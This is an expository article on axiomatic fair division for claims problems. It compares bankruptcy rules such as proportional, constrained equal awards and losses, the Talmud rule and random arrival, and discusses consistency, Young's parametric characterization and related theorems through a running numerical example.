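# Axioms for fair division: finite populations, infinite populations and divisions over time

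## What is a division rule, and what is an axiom?

Fair division is the study of how to share resources or costs among people whose demands conflict. The axiomatic approach states precisely the requirements that a method of sharing ought to meet, then proves which methods meet which requirements. Its applications include bankruptcies, inheritances, taxes, rationed medicines, irrigation ditches and queues for a server. Moulin and Thomson (1997), in *Axiomatic Analysis of Resource Allocation Problems*, trace the modern literature to John Nash's paper on bargaining (1950), Lloyd Shapley's on cooperative games (1953), and Duncan Foley's (1967), which introduced the test that nobody should prefer another person's share to their own.

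The economists Hervé Moulin and William Thomson both shaped later work on fair division. In his textbooks, Moulin classifies the reasons people give for unequal shares. Thomson classifies the axioms in his surveys, and gives most space to those that relate how a rule divides in one problem to how it divides in another.

### The claims problem

The simplest model in the field is the claims problem. Each of *n* agents has a claim on an endowment *E* that is too small, or just large enough, to meet all the claims. Agent *i*'s claim is *cᵢ* and the sum of the claims is *C*, so *E* ≤ *C*. The agents might be creditors of a bankrupt firm, heirs, or patients with prescriptions. They might also be taxpayers, in which case the claims are their incomes and the endowment is the total tax to be raised. Barry O'Neill formalized the model in 1982. In *William Thomson* (2021), an interview by Chun and Chambers,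 Thomson recommends it as an introduction to the subject, partly because stating it takes only *n* + 1 numbers and one inequality, and no economics.

A division lists an award *xᵢ* for each agent. Each award is at least zero and at most the agent's claim, and the awards add up to *E*. A rule is a function that assigns one such division to every problem in the class. A judge with one estate to divide needs only a division, but a rule also specifies what the division would be if the estate were larger or a claim smaller. Most of the theory concerns how the divisions for different problems relate to each other.

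In the Talmud, a man dies owing his three wives 100, 200 and 300. These debts are the claims, and his estate is the endowment. The text prescribes an equal division if the estate is 100 and a division in proportion to the claims if it is 300. If the estate is 200, the wives receive 50, 75 and 75, which is neither equal nor proportional. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) recounts that this pattern puzzled scholars for nearly two thousand years, until Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler found a single rule in 1985 that yields all three divisions.

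Their rule is one of six that come up often. In the formulas below, λ and μ stand for whatever number makes the awards add up to *E*.

| Rule | Award of agent *i* | Claim 100 | Claim 200 | Claim 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | *cᵢE*/*C* | 33⅓ | 66⅔ | 100 |
| Constrained equal awards (CEA) | min{*cᵢ*, λ} | 66⅔ | 66⅔ | 66⅔ |
| Constrained equal losses (CEL) | max{*cᵢ* − μ, 0} | 0 | 50 | 150 |
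| Talmud | min{*cᵢ*/2, λ} if *E* ≤ *C*/2; max{*cᵢ*/2, *cᵢ* − μ} if *E* > *C*/2 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| Random arrival | average, over all orders of arrival, of what *i* collects | 33⅓ | 83⅓ | 83⅓ |
| Sequential priority (order 1, 2, 3) | min{*cᵢ*, what earlier agents leave} | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The proportional rule gives each agent a third of their claim, because the endowment of 200 is a third of the total claims of 600. CEA gives everyone the same amount unless that would exceed somebody's claim, and here it doesn't. CEL equalizes losses instead, as far as the claims allow. The claims exceed the endowment by 400, and an equal split of that shortfall would take 133⅓ from each agent, but the first agent claims only 100. That agent gets nothing, and the other two lose 150 each.

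The Talmud rule works with half-claims, here 50, 100 and 150. When the endowment is below half the total claims, the rule applies CEA to the half-claims, so the first agent gets 50 and the others share the remaining 150. Above that point, everyone gets half their claim, and the rule divides the rest to equalize losses.

Under random arrival, the agents reach the bank in a random order, and each collects a full claim until the money runs out. Each agent's award is the average over all possible orders. Agent 1 arrives first in two of the six orders and takes 100. In the other four, whoever arrives first takes all 200, so agent 1 averages 200/6 = 33⅓. Agents 2 and 3 each collect 200 in the two orders where they arrive first and 100 in the one where they arrive second, after agent 1, so each averages 83⅓. Sequential priority instead uses a single order fixed in advance.

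With only 200 to divide, the smallest claimant gets from 0 to 100, depending on which of the six rules is used. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, credits the proportional rule to Aristotle, CEA and CEL to Maimonides in the twelfth century, and random arrival to O'Neill. Zumer and colleagues say the proportional rule is the most used in practice.

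Any problem can be described as dividing awards or as dividing losses. In this example, there are 200 units to award or 400 units of loss to impose. Two rules are dual if one divides awards exactly as the other divides losses. CEA and CEL are dual. CEA divides 400 among the same claims into 100, 150 and 150, and subtracting these from the claims leaves 0, 50 and 150, which is the CEL division of 200. The proportional, Talmud and random arrival rules are self-dual, meaning that each is its own dual. For example, the Talmud rule divides 400 into 50, 125 and 225, which are also the losses it imposes when it divides 200. Axioms have duals too, so replacing every axiom in a theorem about CEA with its dual gives a theorem about CEL.

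### Reasons for unequal shares

*Fair Distribution*, a chapter of Moulin's 2003 textbook *Fair Division and Collective Welfare*, begins with an old story about a flute that must go to one of four children. The first has far fewer toys than the others. The second cleaned and repaired the flute. The third child's father owns it, and the fourth plays best. Moulin calls these reasons compensation, reward, exogenous rights and fitness. Compensation makes up for disadvantages that people did not choose. Reward is based on what they did. An exogenous right holds however its owner uses the resource (a vote is the standard case), and fitness gives resources to whoever will use them best.

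The claims problem leaves out much of this. Moulin assumes equal exogenous rights, so only a difference in claims can justify a difference in shares. Sequential priority brings unequal rights back in, much as American bankruptcy law does when it ranks classes of creditors. Fitness plays no role, because there is one divisible good and everybody wants more of it. Compensation and reward remain, and how they bear on a case depends on what the claims stand for. If patients hold prescriptions for insulin, a claim measures a need and a missing unit harms one patient about as much as another, so Moulin finds equal losses appealing. Moulin prefers equal awards for sleeping pills or diet pills, where demand does not reflect objective need, and finds the proportional rule compelling for creditors.

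The proportional rule suits creditors because it gives them no incentive to merge or split their claims. Suppose agents 1 and 2 merge their claims into a single claim of 300, alongside agent 3's claim of 300. Under the proportional rule the merged claim receives 100, the same total the two received separately. Under CEA their total would fall from 133⅓ to 100, and under CEL it would rise from 50 to 100. Incentives to merge or split are a nuisance where claims can change hands like bonds, and Moulin notes that the proportional rule is the only one immune to such transfers.

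The intuition that creditors should not profit by reshuffling their claims has now become an axiom, a mathematical property that a rule either has or lacks. The property has limits, since all of these rules take the claims as known. Zumer and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, claimants choose what to report and pay to support it, and the proportional rule induces honest reports only if proving a true claim costs nothing and each unit of false claim costs at least one unit.

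### What an axiom requires

An axiom in mathematical logic is something obviously true, but Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025) point out in *What's in an axiom?* that an axiom in the study of collective decisions is something obviously desirable. They add that people can dispute what is obviously desirable, so somebody has to argue for an axiom in ordinary moral or practical terms before the mathematics starts. Thomson says in the interview with Chun and Chambers that a person on the street should understand the idea behind an axiom and endorse it, at least in some circumstances, but allows exceptions for technical axioms that help make a hard model tractable.

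In *Fair Allocation Rules*, Thomson (2007) distinguishes two kinds of axioms. A punctual axiom applies to each problem separately, so a single division can show that a rule violates it. A relational axiom constrains how a rule's divisions of different problems relate to each other, so finding a violation requires comparing those divisions.

Balance is a punctual axiom that requires the awards to add up to exactly what is available. Feasibility is weaker and requires only that they not exceed it, so a rule that discarded a tenth of every estate would be feasible but not balanced. Equal treatment of equals is also punctual. It requires that agents with the same claim receive the same award, and of the six rules only sequential priority fails it.

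Anonymity is similar to equal treatment, but it is relational and stronger. It requires that when agents trade claims, their awards also trade places, so that names never matter. Anonymity implies equal treatment because if two agents with equal claims swap them, the problem does not change, but their awards must swap, so the awards must be equal. The converse is false. For example, a rule could use CEA when agent 1 has the largest claim and divide proportionally otherwise. This rule always gives equal awards to agents with equal claims, but it violates anonymity because the awards can depend on whether the agent with the largest claim is agent 1.

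Continuity requires that small changes in the claims or the endowment cause only small changes in the awards. Without it, a clerical error of one unit could take away most of someone's award. For example, a rule violates continuity if it uses CEA when the endowment is at most half the total claims and CEL when it is more. With claims of 100, 200 and 300, an endowment of 300 gives everyone 100. An endowment of 301 gives awards of ⅓, 100⅓ and 200⅓, so adding one unit to the endowment reduces the first agent's award from 100 to ⅓.

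That rule also violates resource monotonicity, the requirement that no agent lose when there is more to divide. The companion axiom, population monotonicity, concerns new arrivals: if more agents come and the endowment stays fixed, no agent already present gains. (A third monotonicity axiom, for claims, requires that an agent whose own claim rises not receive less. All three appear side by side in the definitions of Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Historical claims problems*.)

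Thomson derives the resource and population axioms from one moral idea, solidarity. When circumstances change and nobody involved is responsible, the change should affect everyone in the same direction. Balance determines the direction. If the endowment grows, the awards must add up to more, so somebody gains, and therefore nobody may lose. If a newcomer arrives and takes a share, the others have less between them, so somebody loses, and therefore nobody may gain.

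In the claims problem these demands are easy to meet. The proportional rule, CEA, CEL and the Talmud rule each raise or maintain every award as a single parameter increases, until the endowment is used up. A larger endowment allows a higher parameter, and a new claimant forces a lower one. Sequential priority also meets both demands, because a larger endowment never hurts an agent in the line and extra people ahead never help. Random arrival averages over such lines, so it inherits both properties. *Stable partitions for proportional generalized claims problems* (2023) lists continuity and resource monotonicity among the properties common to the main symmetric rules and sequential priority. Axioms are rarely this compatible in other models. Thomson's 2014 survey remarks that many rules for claims problems satisfy several principles that are too strong for other models of allocation.

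Besides solidarity, Thomson describes a second family of relational axioms, called robustness, which require that the division not depend too heavily on incidental features of how someone describes the problem. Consistency is a relational axiom about populations. It compares a group's division with the one the remaining members would get after some leave with their awards. Scale invariance, another relational axiom, relates a problem to the same problem with all amounts multiplied by the same number.

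### From axioms to theorems

Many rules usually satisfy any single axiom, but two axioms together can narrow the choice much further. Dagan (1996), in *New Characterizations of Old Bankruptcy Rules*, uses an axiom under which any part of a claim above the endowment is irrelevant, because nobody can receive more than there is. In the example with an estate of 200, this means the claim of 300 can be cut to 200 without changing the awards. Agents 2 and 3 then have equal claims, so any rule that also satisfies equal treatment must give them equal awards. CEA, the Talmud rule and random arrival do so. The proportional rule and CEL do not, and since both satisfy equal treatment, they must violate Dagan's axiom.

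Adding more axioms may eventually leave only one rule. A characterization theorem shows that a given rule, or family of rules, is the only one that satisfies a given list of axioms. An impossibility theorem shows that no rule satisfies every axiom on a given list.

Juan Moreno-Ternero and Antonio Villar (2004) gave a short characterization of a two-agent rule known as the contested garment rule, or concede-and-divide. Each agent concedes to the other whatever part of the endowment exceeds their own claim, and they split the rest equally. If one person claims all of a garment worth 100 and the other claims half, the second concedes 50 and they split the other 50, so the first gets 75 and the second gets 25. The Talmud rule gives the same result for two agents.

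The theorem uses two axioms, self-duality and the reasonable lower bound. The reasonable lower bound guarantees each of two agents at least half of their claim or half of the endowment, whichever is smaller. Concede-and-divide is the only two-agent rule that satisfies both axioms.

To see that it is the only one, let the claims be *c₁* ≤ *c₂* and consider three ranges of the endowment.

- If *E* ≤ *c₁*, both agents are guaranteed *E*/2. That already uses up the endowment, so each gets exactly *E*/2.
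- If *c₁* < *E* ≤ *c₂*, agent 1 is guaranteed *c₁*/2. The total loss *C* − *E* is at least *c₁*, so agent 1 would also receive at least *c₁*/2 if that amount were the endowment. By self-duality, agent 1's loss in the original problem is at least *c₁*/2. Hence agent 1 gets exactly *c₁*/2, and agent 2 gets the rest.
- If *E* > *c₂*, the total loss is below *c₁*. The first case, applied to losses, makes the two losses equal.

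Concede-and-divide gives these awards in all three ranges, and checking each range confirms that it meets both axioms.

It remains to show that neither axiom is redundant. The standard method is to drop each axiom in turn and find another rule that satisfies the rest. The proportional rule is self-dual, but with claims of 100 and 300 and an endowment of 100, it gives the first agent 25, less than the 50 that the lower bound guarantees. CEA meets the bound, but with the same claims it splits an endowment of 200 into 100 and 100. It is therefore not self-dual, because a self-dual rule must give each agent half of their claim when the endowment is half of the total claims, which here means 50 and 150. Thomson (2001), in *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications to game theory*, counts this check of independence among the concerns of any axiomatic study.

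*Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026) characterizes a family of rules that first give every agent a fixed minimum (or the whole claim, if that is smaller) and then divide the rest in proportion to what each agent is still owed. With a minimum of 30, the agents receive about 45, 67 and 88 from the estate of 200. As the minimum rises from zero, the division moves from that of the proportional rule to that of CEA.

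Thomson (2023) argues in *Characterizations and Impossibilities* that the purpose of such theorems is to learn what axioms imply in combination and what must be given up to have each of them, rather than to justify favourite rules. A characterization of a known rule is one possible outcome of that inquiry. So a theorem gives someone a reason to adopt its rule only if they already accept all the axioms for the problem they face.

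### Potential agents and present agents

Population monotonicity and consistency compare groups of different sizes, so a rule has to cover all of those groups. The definition of a rule allows it to treat them quite differently. For example, a rule could use CEL for two agents and CEA for three. If the agents with claims of 100 and 300 divide 200, they then get 0 and 200. When the agent with the claim of 200 arrives, everyone gets 66⅔, so the first agent gains from the arrival. CEL and CEA are each respectable on their own, and only an axiom that links populations can exclude this combination of them.

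To state such axioms, Thomson and most other writers imagine an infinite pool of potential agents, one for each natural number. Any finite group from the pool may have claims on an endowment, and the rule must specify a division for every such group. The infinite pool is convenient because another agent can always arrive and proofs can use as many extra agents as necessary.

Even when the pool of potential agents is infinite, each problem includes only finitely many of them, and a theorem that holds "for any number of agents" holds for any finite number. For example, suppose a sequential priority rule serves the agent with the highest number first. The rule works for any finite group, because some agent in the group has the highest number. It would fail if the whole infinite pool were present at once, because no agent would have the highest number and so none could be served first.

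## What does consistency demand, and which rules meet it?

The rule that combines CEA for three agents with CEL for two gives each agent 66⅔ from the estate of 200. If agent 1 collects this award and leaves, agents 2 and 3, who claim 200 and 300, have 133⅓ left between them. If a judge then applies the rule to the two of them, CEL gives agent 2 only 16⅔, which is 50 less than before, and agent 3 the other 116⅔. The consistency axiom excludes this change, because neither claim has changed and agent 1 took exactly what the rule prescribed.

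### The reduced problem

Suppose a rule divides an endowment *E* among a group *N*, giving each agent *i* an award *xᵢ*. Some agents then leave with their awards, and a smaller group *N′* stays. In the reduced problem for *N′*, the members keep their claims and divide what remains of *E*. By balance, this remainder equals the sum of their awards *xᵢ*. No award exceeds a claim, so the remainder does not exceed the sum of their claims. The reduced problem is therefore a claims problem, and the rule applies to it. The rule is consistent if, for every original problem and every remaining group *N′*, it gives each member *i* of *N′* the same award *xᵢ* in the reduced problem as in the original.

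The Talmud rule divides the 200 into 50, 75 and 75. If agent 1 leaves with 50, the endowment falls to 150 and the remaining half-claims are 100 and 150. The endowment is below their sum, so the rule applies CEA to the half-claims, and agents 2 and 3 get 75 each, as before. If agent 3 leaves with 75 instead, agents 1 and 2 divide 125 and again get 50 and 75.

Random arrival gives agents 1, 2 and 3 awards of 33⅓, 83⅓ and 83⅓. If agent 3 leaves with 83⅓, agents 1 and 2 divide the remaining 116⅔. If agent 1 arrives first, she takes 100 and agent 2 gets 16⅔, and if agent 2 arrives first, she takes everything. The averages are 50 and 66⅔, so agent 1 gains 16⅔ at agent 2's expense. Agent 1 gains because she collects money only by arriving first, which happens in a third of the orders with three agents and in half of them with two. Dietzenbacher, Tamura and Thomson (2023), in *Partial-implementation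 invariance and claims problems*, run a similar check on the same estate. They pay agent 2 first and keep her on the list with a claim of zero, and agent 1's award again rises to 50. If agent 1 leaves instead, the other two still get 83⅓ each, but a consistent rule must pass every such check.

Weaker versions of the axiom apply only to some departures. Bilateral consistency applies only when exactly two agents remain. Null claims consistency applies only when the agents who leave claim nothing. Random arrival satisfies the null claims version because someone who claims nothing takes nothing, wherever they stand in line.

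Converse consistency works in the opposite direction, from pairs to the whole group. If a division gives every pair of agents what the rule would give them in their reduced problem, the rule must choose that division for the whole group. Random arrival violates this too. Suppose three agents claim 100, 200 and 300 from a total of 200, and consider the division 50, 75, 75. For two agents, random arrival coincides with concede-and-divide, which splits 125 into 50 and 75 whether the claims are 100 and 200 or 100 and 300, and splits 150 equally between claims of 200 and 300. The division therefore matches the rule for every pair, but random arrival doesn't choose it for all three agents.

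### Parametric rules

The proportional rule, CEA, CEL and the Talmud rule are all consistent, and the reason lies in a form that they share. A parametric rule has a function *f*(*c*, λ), which gives the award of an agent with claim *c* when a common parameter equals λ. The function is continuous and never decreases as λ rises. At the lowest value of λ it equals zero, and at the highest it equals the full claim. To solve a problem, one raises λ until the awards use up the endowment. Stovall (2013), in *Asymmetric Parametric Division Rules*, gives these functions for three of the rules:

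| Rule | *f*(*c*, λ) | Range of λ | λ for the estate of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | λ*c* | 0 to 1 | ⅓ |
| CEA | min{*c*, λ} | 0 to ∞ | 66⅔ |
| CEL | max{0, *c* + λ} | −∞ to 0 | −150 |

The Talmud rule's function joins a CEA piece and a CEL piece end to end at half the claim.

In *'Hydraulic' rationing* (2000), Marek Kaminski represents division rules as systems of connected vessels. Each agent is a vessel whose capacity equals the agent's claim, the endowment is the water, and λ is the common water level. For CEA, the vessels are cylinders of equal width standing on the same floor, with heights equal to the claims. For CEL, the same cylinders hang with their tops aligned, so the tallest begins to fill first. For the proportional rule, the vessels have equal heights and their widths are proportional to the claims.

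The picture also shows why parametric rules are consistent. If someone seals off one vessel and removes it with its water, the level in the others stays the same. In the formula, the remaining awards at the old λ still add up to exactly what remains. Another λ might give the same total, but since no award falls as λ rises, it must then give the same awards.

### Young's theorem

In 1987 the economist Peyton Young proved the converse, that any rule satisfying equal treatment of equals, continuity and consistency is parametric. The three axioms thus characterize the parametric family. Stovall states the theorem with bilateral consistency, which is enough for the result to hold.

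The proof compares each agent in a problem with an agent outside it, who always exists because the pool of potential agents is infinite. The argument is simplest for rules under which a larger endowment gives strictly more to every agent with a positive claim, a case that Dietzenbacher and colleagues treat first in their version of the theorem. Let the outside agent claim 1. When an agent with claim *c* shares an endowment with the outside agent, let *f*(*c*, λ) be the amount this agent receives if the outside agent receives λ. The remaining step is to show that the awards in any problem all correspond to the same λ.

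Suppose two agents *i* and *j* receive *xᵢ* and *xⱼ* in some larger problem. We group them with the outside agent and raise the endowment from zero until *i* and *j* together hold *xᵢ* + *xⱼ*. Let λ be the amount the outside agent then holds. Next, we remove one agent at a time.

- If the outside agent leaves, *i* and *j* face the same reduced problem as they would if everyone else left the original one. By consistency, they hold exactly *xᵢ* and *xⱼ*.
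- If *j* leaves, *i* and the outside agent hold *xᵢ* and λ, so *xᵢ* = *f*(*cᵢ*, λ).
- If *i* leaves, the same reasoning gives *xⱼ* = *f*(*cⱼ*, λ).

Because awards strictly increase with λ, only one value of λ produces *xᵢ*. Repeating the argument with each other agent in place of *j* therefore gives the same λ, so this value produces everyone's award.

Equal treatment ensures that *f* depends on an agent's claim, not name. Suppose *k* has the same claim as *j* and joins a problem between *i* and *j*, with enough extra endowment that *i* and *j* together still receive the same total. Consistency leaves their awards unchanged, and equal treatment gives *k* as much as *j*. If *j* then leaves with its award, consistency implies that *i* and *k* divide the rest just as *i* and *j* did originally.

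The proof needs continuity when it adds a new agent. As the endowment grows, the joint award of *i* and *j* moves from zero to the sum of their claims without jumps, so at some endowment it equals *xᵢ* + *xⱼ*. Without continuity, the joint award might skip that total, and the proof would have nothing to compare.

The general case is harder because comparing agents with one outside agent may not be enough. Under CEA, an outside agent who claims 1 stops gaining at 1, while agents who claim 100 and 200 continue to gain, so λ = 1 would correspond to many different awards for them. Dietzenbacher and colleagues solve this by comparing each agent with outside agents of every possible claim and taking a weighted average of the results. They work with a fixed group of agents and assume resource monotonicity as a fourth axiom. Young didn't need to assume it because his three axioms imply it, which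 Stovall describes as an important step in Young's proof.

Without continuity, a rule can be consistent and satisfy equal treatment but have no parametric representation. One example serves agents in increasing order of their claims and divides equally among agents with equal claims. It isn't continuous, since claims of 100 and 100 on an endowment of 100 give 50 each, while claims of 100 and 101 give 100 and 0. A parametric representation would need a separate interval of values of λ for each possible claim, over which only the awards of agents with that claim increase. These intervals could not overlap, and each would contain a rational number, but there are uncountably many possible claims and only countably many rational numbers. Stovall uses this counting argument on a closely related rule.

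Young also connected parametric rules to the maximization of social welfare. A parametric rule chooses the awards that maximize a sum with one term per agent, each depending only on that agent's claim and award. For example, the proportional rule minimizes the sum of *xᵢ*²/*cᵢ*, CEA minimizes the sum of *xᵢ*², and CEL minimizes the sum of the squared losses (*cᵢ* − *xᵢ*)². At the optimum, moving a little money between two agents who are not at a limit does not increase the sum, and λ measures their shared marginal value. So anyone who accepts Young's three axioms must divide as if there were a single standard for comparing agents' awards, although no such standard appears in the axioms.

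### Rules that treat equals differently

Many rules used in practice violate equal treatment. Stovall's examples include queues for tickets and American bankruptcy law, which gives federal taxes priority over other claims. Parametric rules can be generalized to cover such cases by giving each agent *i* a separate function *fᵢ*. Under sequential priority in the order 1, 2, 3, agent 1's award rises from zero to the full claim as λ goes from 0 to 1, agent 2's as λ goes from 1 to 2, and so on. For the estate of 200, λ is 1.5, so agent 1 receives the full claim of 100 and agent 2 receives 100, half of the claim of 200.

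Simply deleting equal treatment from Young's list also admits rules that have no parametric representation, as an example of Stovall's shows. Let agents 1 and 2 each claim either 100 or 200. The rule serves agent 1 first if their claims are equal and agent 2 first if they differ. For claims in between, the division changes gradually. All other agents wait until these two have received their claims in full. Stovall shows that such a rule can be continuous, consistent and resource monotonic. If it had a parametric representation, then as λ rose the agents would have to collect in this order: agent 1 with a claim of 100, agent 2 with 100, agent 1 with 200, agent 2 with 200, and then agent 1 with 100 again. This order is circular, so no such representation exists.

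Consistency does not rule out the circle because the same person never appears twice in one problem with different claims. Stovall therefore adds an axiom, intrapersonal consistency, which requires that indirect comparisons of this kind, made through another agent, not contradict each other. He also adds a technical axiom to exclude rules like the one that serves claims in increasing order. Together with continuity, bilateral consistency and resource monotonicity, these two axioms characterize the asymmetric parametric rules. He left open whether resource monotonicity follows from the other four. Neither new axiom is necessary if a larger endowment always gives strictly more to every agent with a positive claim.

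*Parametric rationing methods* (Kaminski 2006) generalizes Young's theorem by giving each agent a type, which may be a claim or something more complex, and requiring equal awards only for agents of the same type. The theorem then holds for every separable space of types, in which some countable list of types comes arbitrarily close to every type. If a type consists of a name and a claim, the result covers asymmetric rules with no axioms beyond Young's. Stovall points out that one person must then be able to appear several times in the same problem with different claims. That assumption lets consistency break the circle directly, but it's hard to say what such a problem would mean for an actual bankruptcy.

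Consistency allows a great deal of favouritism between agents. Flores Szwagrzak et al., in *Priority and proportionality in bankruptcy*, note that all the major families of rules satisfy continuity and consistency. The paper uses these two axioms, with two others, to characterize proportional rules with priorities among creditors.

### From two agents to any number

A rule for two agents is often easier to agree on than a rule for ten. Concede-and-divide, for example, has a simple rationale for two agents, but with three it isn't obvious who concedes what to whom. One can therefore choose a two-agent rule first and look for a consistent extension, which is a consistent rule for any number of agents that matches the chosen rule when there are only two.

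A resource monotonic two-agent rule has at most one such extension. Suppose that two extensions produced different divisions *x* and *y* in the same problem. Both add up to the endowment, so some agent *i* gets more in *x* and some agent *j* gets more in *y*. By consistency, the two-agent rule divides *xᵢ* + *xⱼ* into *xᵢ* and *xⱼ*, and *yᵢ* + *yⱼ* into *yᵢ* and *yⱼ*. If one of these totals is larger, either *i* or *j* gets less from the larger total, which contradicts resource monotonicity. If they are equal, the rule has divided the same amount in two ways, which is impossible. The same argument shows that every consistent, resource monotonic rule is also conversely consistent.

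The Elevator Lemma, which Thomson named, extends results from two agents to any number. If a bilaterally consistent rule *S* and a conversely consistent rule *S′* coincide for two agents, they coincide for every group. To prove this, let *x* be the division that *S* chooses for a group of more than two agents. Since *S* is bilaterally consistent, it gives each pair its part of *x* in the reduced problem, and *S′* does the same because the rules agree on pairs. Since *S′* is conversely consistent, it must then choose *x* for the whole group.

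The lemma extends the characterization of concede-and-divide by self-duality and the reasonable lower bound to a characterization of the Talmud rule. The Talmud rule is conversely consistent and coincides with concede-and-divide for two agents. So a bilaterally consistent rule that meets both axioms for two agents must be the Talmud rule for every group.

Several other rules coincide with concede-and-divide for two agents, including random arrival and O'Neill's minimal overlap rule. When the largest claim is at least the endowment, the minimal overlap rule nests the claims and divides each part of the endowment equally among the agents who claim it. With an endowment of 300, all three agents share the first hundred, agents 2 and 3 share the second, and agent 3 takes the last, so the awards are 33⅓, 83⅓ and 183⅓. If agent 2 leaves with 83⅓, agent 1's award rises to 50, so the rule is inconsistent.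 The Talmud rule is the only consistent rule that coincides with concede-and-divide for two agents.

Other two-agent rules have no consistent extension. Dietzenbacher and colleagues show that averaging CEA and CEL, an apparently reasonable compromise, is inconsistent for claims of 100, 200 and 300 and an endowment of 240. CEA gives 80 to each agent and CEL gives 0, 70 and 170, so the averages are 40, 75 and 125. When agent 3 leaves with 125, the average rule divides the remaining 115 into 32½ and 82½, so agent 1 gets 7½ less than before.

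One could keep the average for two agents and look for a better rule for three. Thomson's *On the Existence of Consistent Rules to Adjudicate Conflicting Claims* develops a general geometric technique for deciding when this is possible. The technique uses the path of awards, the curve that a rule's division traces as the endowment grows from zero to the sum of the claims. For three agents the path is in three dimensions, and consistency requires that its projection onto the plane of any two agents match the path for those two. If both awards in each two-agent path always rise with the endowment, two of the projections determine the whole path, and the only remaining check is whether the third fits.

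For the average of CEA and CEL, the check fails when agents with claims of 100, 200 and 300 divide an endowment of 140.

- Agents 1 and 2 would divide 80 into 20 and 60, the average of an equal split and the CEL division of 0 and 80.
- Agents 1 and 3 would divide 80 into 20 and 60 for the same reason.
- The only division of 140 that suits both of these pairs is therefore 20, 60, 60. If agent 1 received more than 20, the other two would each have to receive more than 60 and the total would exceed 140. If agent 1 received less, the total would fall short.
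- Agents 2 and 3 would then have 120 between them. CEA gives them 60 each and CEL gives them 10 and 110, so the average rule requires 35 and 85, not 60 and 60.

No consistent rule can therefore average CEA and CEL for two agents. More generally, Thomson's 2014 survey reports that a weighted average of the two rules has a consistent extension only if all the weight is always on CEA or always on CEL. Averaging causes the inconsistency, since CEA and CEL are both consistent. Random arrival fails in the same way because it is an average of sequential priority rules, which are each consistent.

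Other kinds of compromise are consistent. The Talmud rule switches from CEA to CEL at half of each claim, and Moreno-Ternero and Villar (2006) defined a family of rules that switch at some other fraction. With a fraction of one quarter, the estate of 200 first gives the agents 25, 50 and 75. The remaining 50 goes to agent 3, who has the largest outstanding loss, so the division is 25, 50 and 125. Every rule in this family is parametric and hence consistent. Rules that guarantee a fixed minimum before dividing proportionally are consistent compromises between CEA and the proportional rule. Thomson's survey shows that consistency requires the minimum to be the same number for every group, except where small claims limit it.

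Consistency can also conflict with other attractive ideas. Under Dagan's axiom, the part of a claim above the endowment is irrelevant. A modified proportional rule satisfies this axiom by cutting every claim down to the endowment before dividing in proportion to claims. Claims of 2, 4 and 6 on an endowment of 6 then yield awards of 1, 2 and 3. If the third agent leaves with 3, only 3 remains, so the second agent's claim is cut from 4 to 3 and the first agent's award rises from 1 to 1⅕. Dagan and Volij proved in 1997 that the two-agent version of this rule has no consistent extension. A rule that satisfies both Dagan's axiom and consistency therefore cannot be proportional, even in this modified form.

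### Is consistency a fairness principle?

Michel Balinski and Peyton Young, who studied how to apportion seats in legislatures, read consistency as the principle that "every part of a fair division should be fair". However, some very unfair rules satisfy the axiom. Sequential priority in the order 1, 2, 3 gives the agents 100, 100 and 0. If agent 1 leaves with 100, agent 2 still takes the remaining 100 and agent 3 still gets nothing. Every part of this division agrees with the rule, but the division is still unfair. Balinski and Young's principle implies that the parts of a division are fair if the whole is fair, but it doesn't establish that the whole is fair.

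For this reason, many writers call consistency an operational principle instead. A consistent rule lets a trustee pay creditors at different times without having to revise the remaining creditors' awards. It can also help people form groups. *Stable partitions for proportional generalized claims problems* recounts a theorem of Gallo and Inarra (2018) about agents who can form coalitions, each with its own endowment to divide. If every coalition uses the same continuous, resource monotonic and consistent rule, the agents can always sort themselves into coalitions that no group would want to leave to form a new one.

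Part of the explanation is that under such a rule, two agents never disagree about which of two coalitions containing them both is better. The rule divides their joint award the same way in both coalitions, so neither loses when that award is larger. Under random arrival they can disagree. For example, agents 1 and 2 might form a pair with an endowment of 116⅔, or join agent 3 in a group with an endowment of 200. Agent 1 prefers the pair, where it receives 50 instead of 33⅓, and agent 2 prefers the larger group, where it receives 83⅓ instead of 66⅔.

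These are practical advantages, and one could value them without thinking that an inconsistent rule wrongs anybody. Thomson replied in a 2012 essay on the interpretation of consistency. He rejected the existing fairness interpretations but argued that the axiom rests on a different fairness principle, solidarity. Solidarity requires that a departure the remaining agents did not cause affect them all in the same direction. Balance requires their awards to add up to the same total as before. If nobody may gain while another loses, then no award can change, as consistency requires.

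The argument needs both premises. Consider a rule that discards a tenth of every endowment and divides the rest proportionally. From the estate of 200 it gives 30, 60 and 90. If agent 3 leaves with 90, the other two have 110 available and receive 33 and 66. Both gain, so the rule satisfies solidarity, but it isn't consistent. Random arrival satisfies balance but violates solidarity, since agent 3's departure makes agent 1 richer and agent 2 poorer. Agent 2 can object that this change has nothing to do with either of them.

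Thomson's argument doesn't exclude sequential priority, under which nobody's award changes when others leave. But sequential priority also satisfies resource monotonicity and population monotonicity, which express solidarity too. If an axiom couldn't be about fairness when a dictatorial rule satisfied it, these two wouldn't be about fairness either. Solidarity restricts how awards may change but not what they are initially, which is why Young's theorem needs equal treatment as a separate axiom.

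A better reply for a defender of random arrival is that agent 3 received an average over all orders of arrival, which isn't what agent 3 would have taken in any single order. No order would therefore leave 116⅔ for agents 1 and 2, and the defender can deny that they should divide it as though they had been the only claimants from the start. The reduced problem records only their claims and the remaining money, so a rule defined on claims problems must give the same division whether agent 3 has left or was never there. Accepting consistency means accepting that this difference doesn't matter. That is easy to accept for creditors, who are owed the same amount whoever has already collected, but harder if the presence of other claimants is part of what justifies a person's share.

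## What do scale invariance and the composition axioms add?

Young's theorem leaves a very large family of rules. A parametric rule may switch from equal awards to equal losses at any fraction of the claims, or guarantee any minimum, because consistency only relates a problem to the smaller problems that remain when some agents leave. Scale invariance and the two composition axioms relate problems with the same agents but different amounts, and together they exclude most of these rules.

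### Large problems and small ones

A rule is scale invariant if multiplying every claim and the endowment by the same positive number multiplies every award by that number. For example, if the claims are 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 and the estate is 20,000, the rule must give each agent a hundred times what it gives from the estate of 200. All six rules in the running example satisfy the axiom. (Utility-scale invariance, an axiom from bargaining theory, is a different requirement.)

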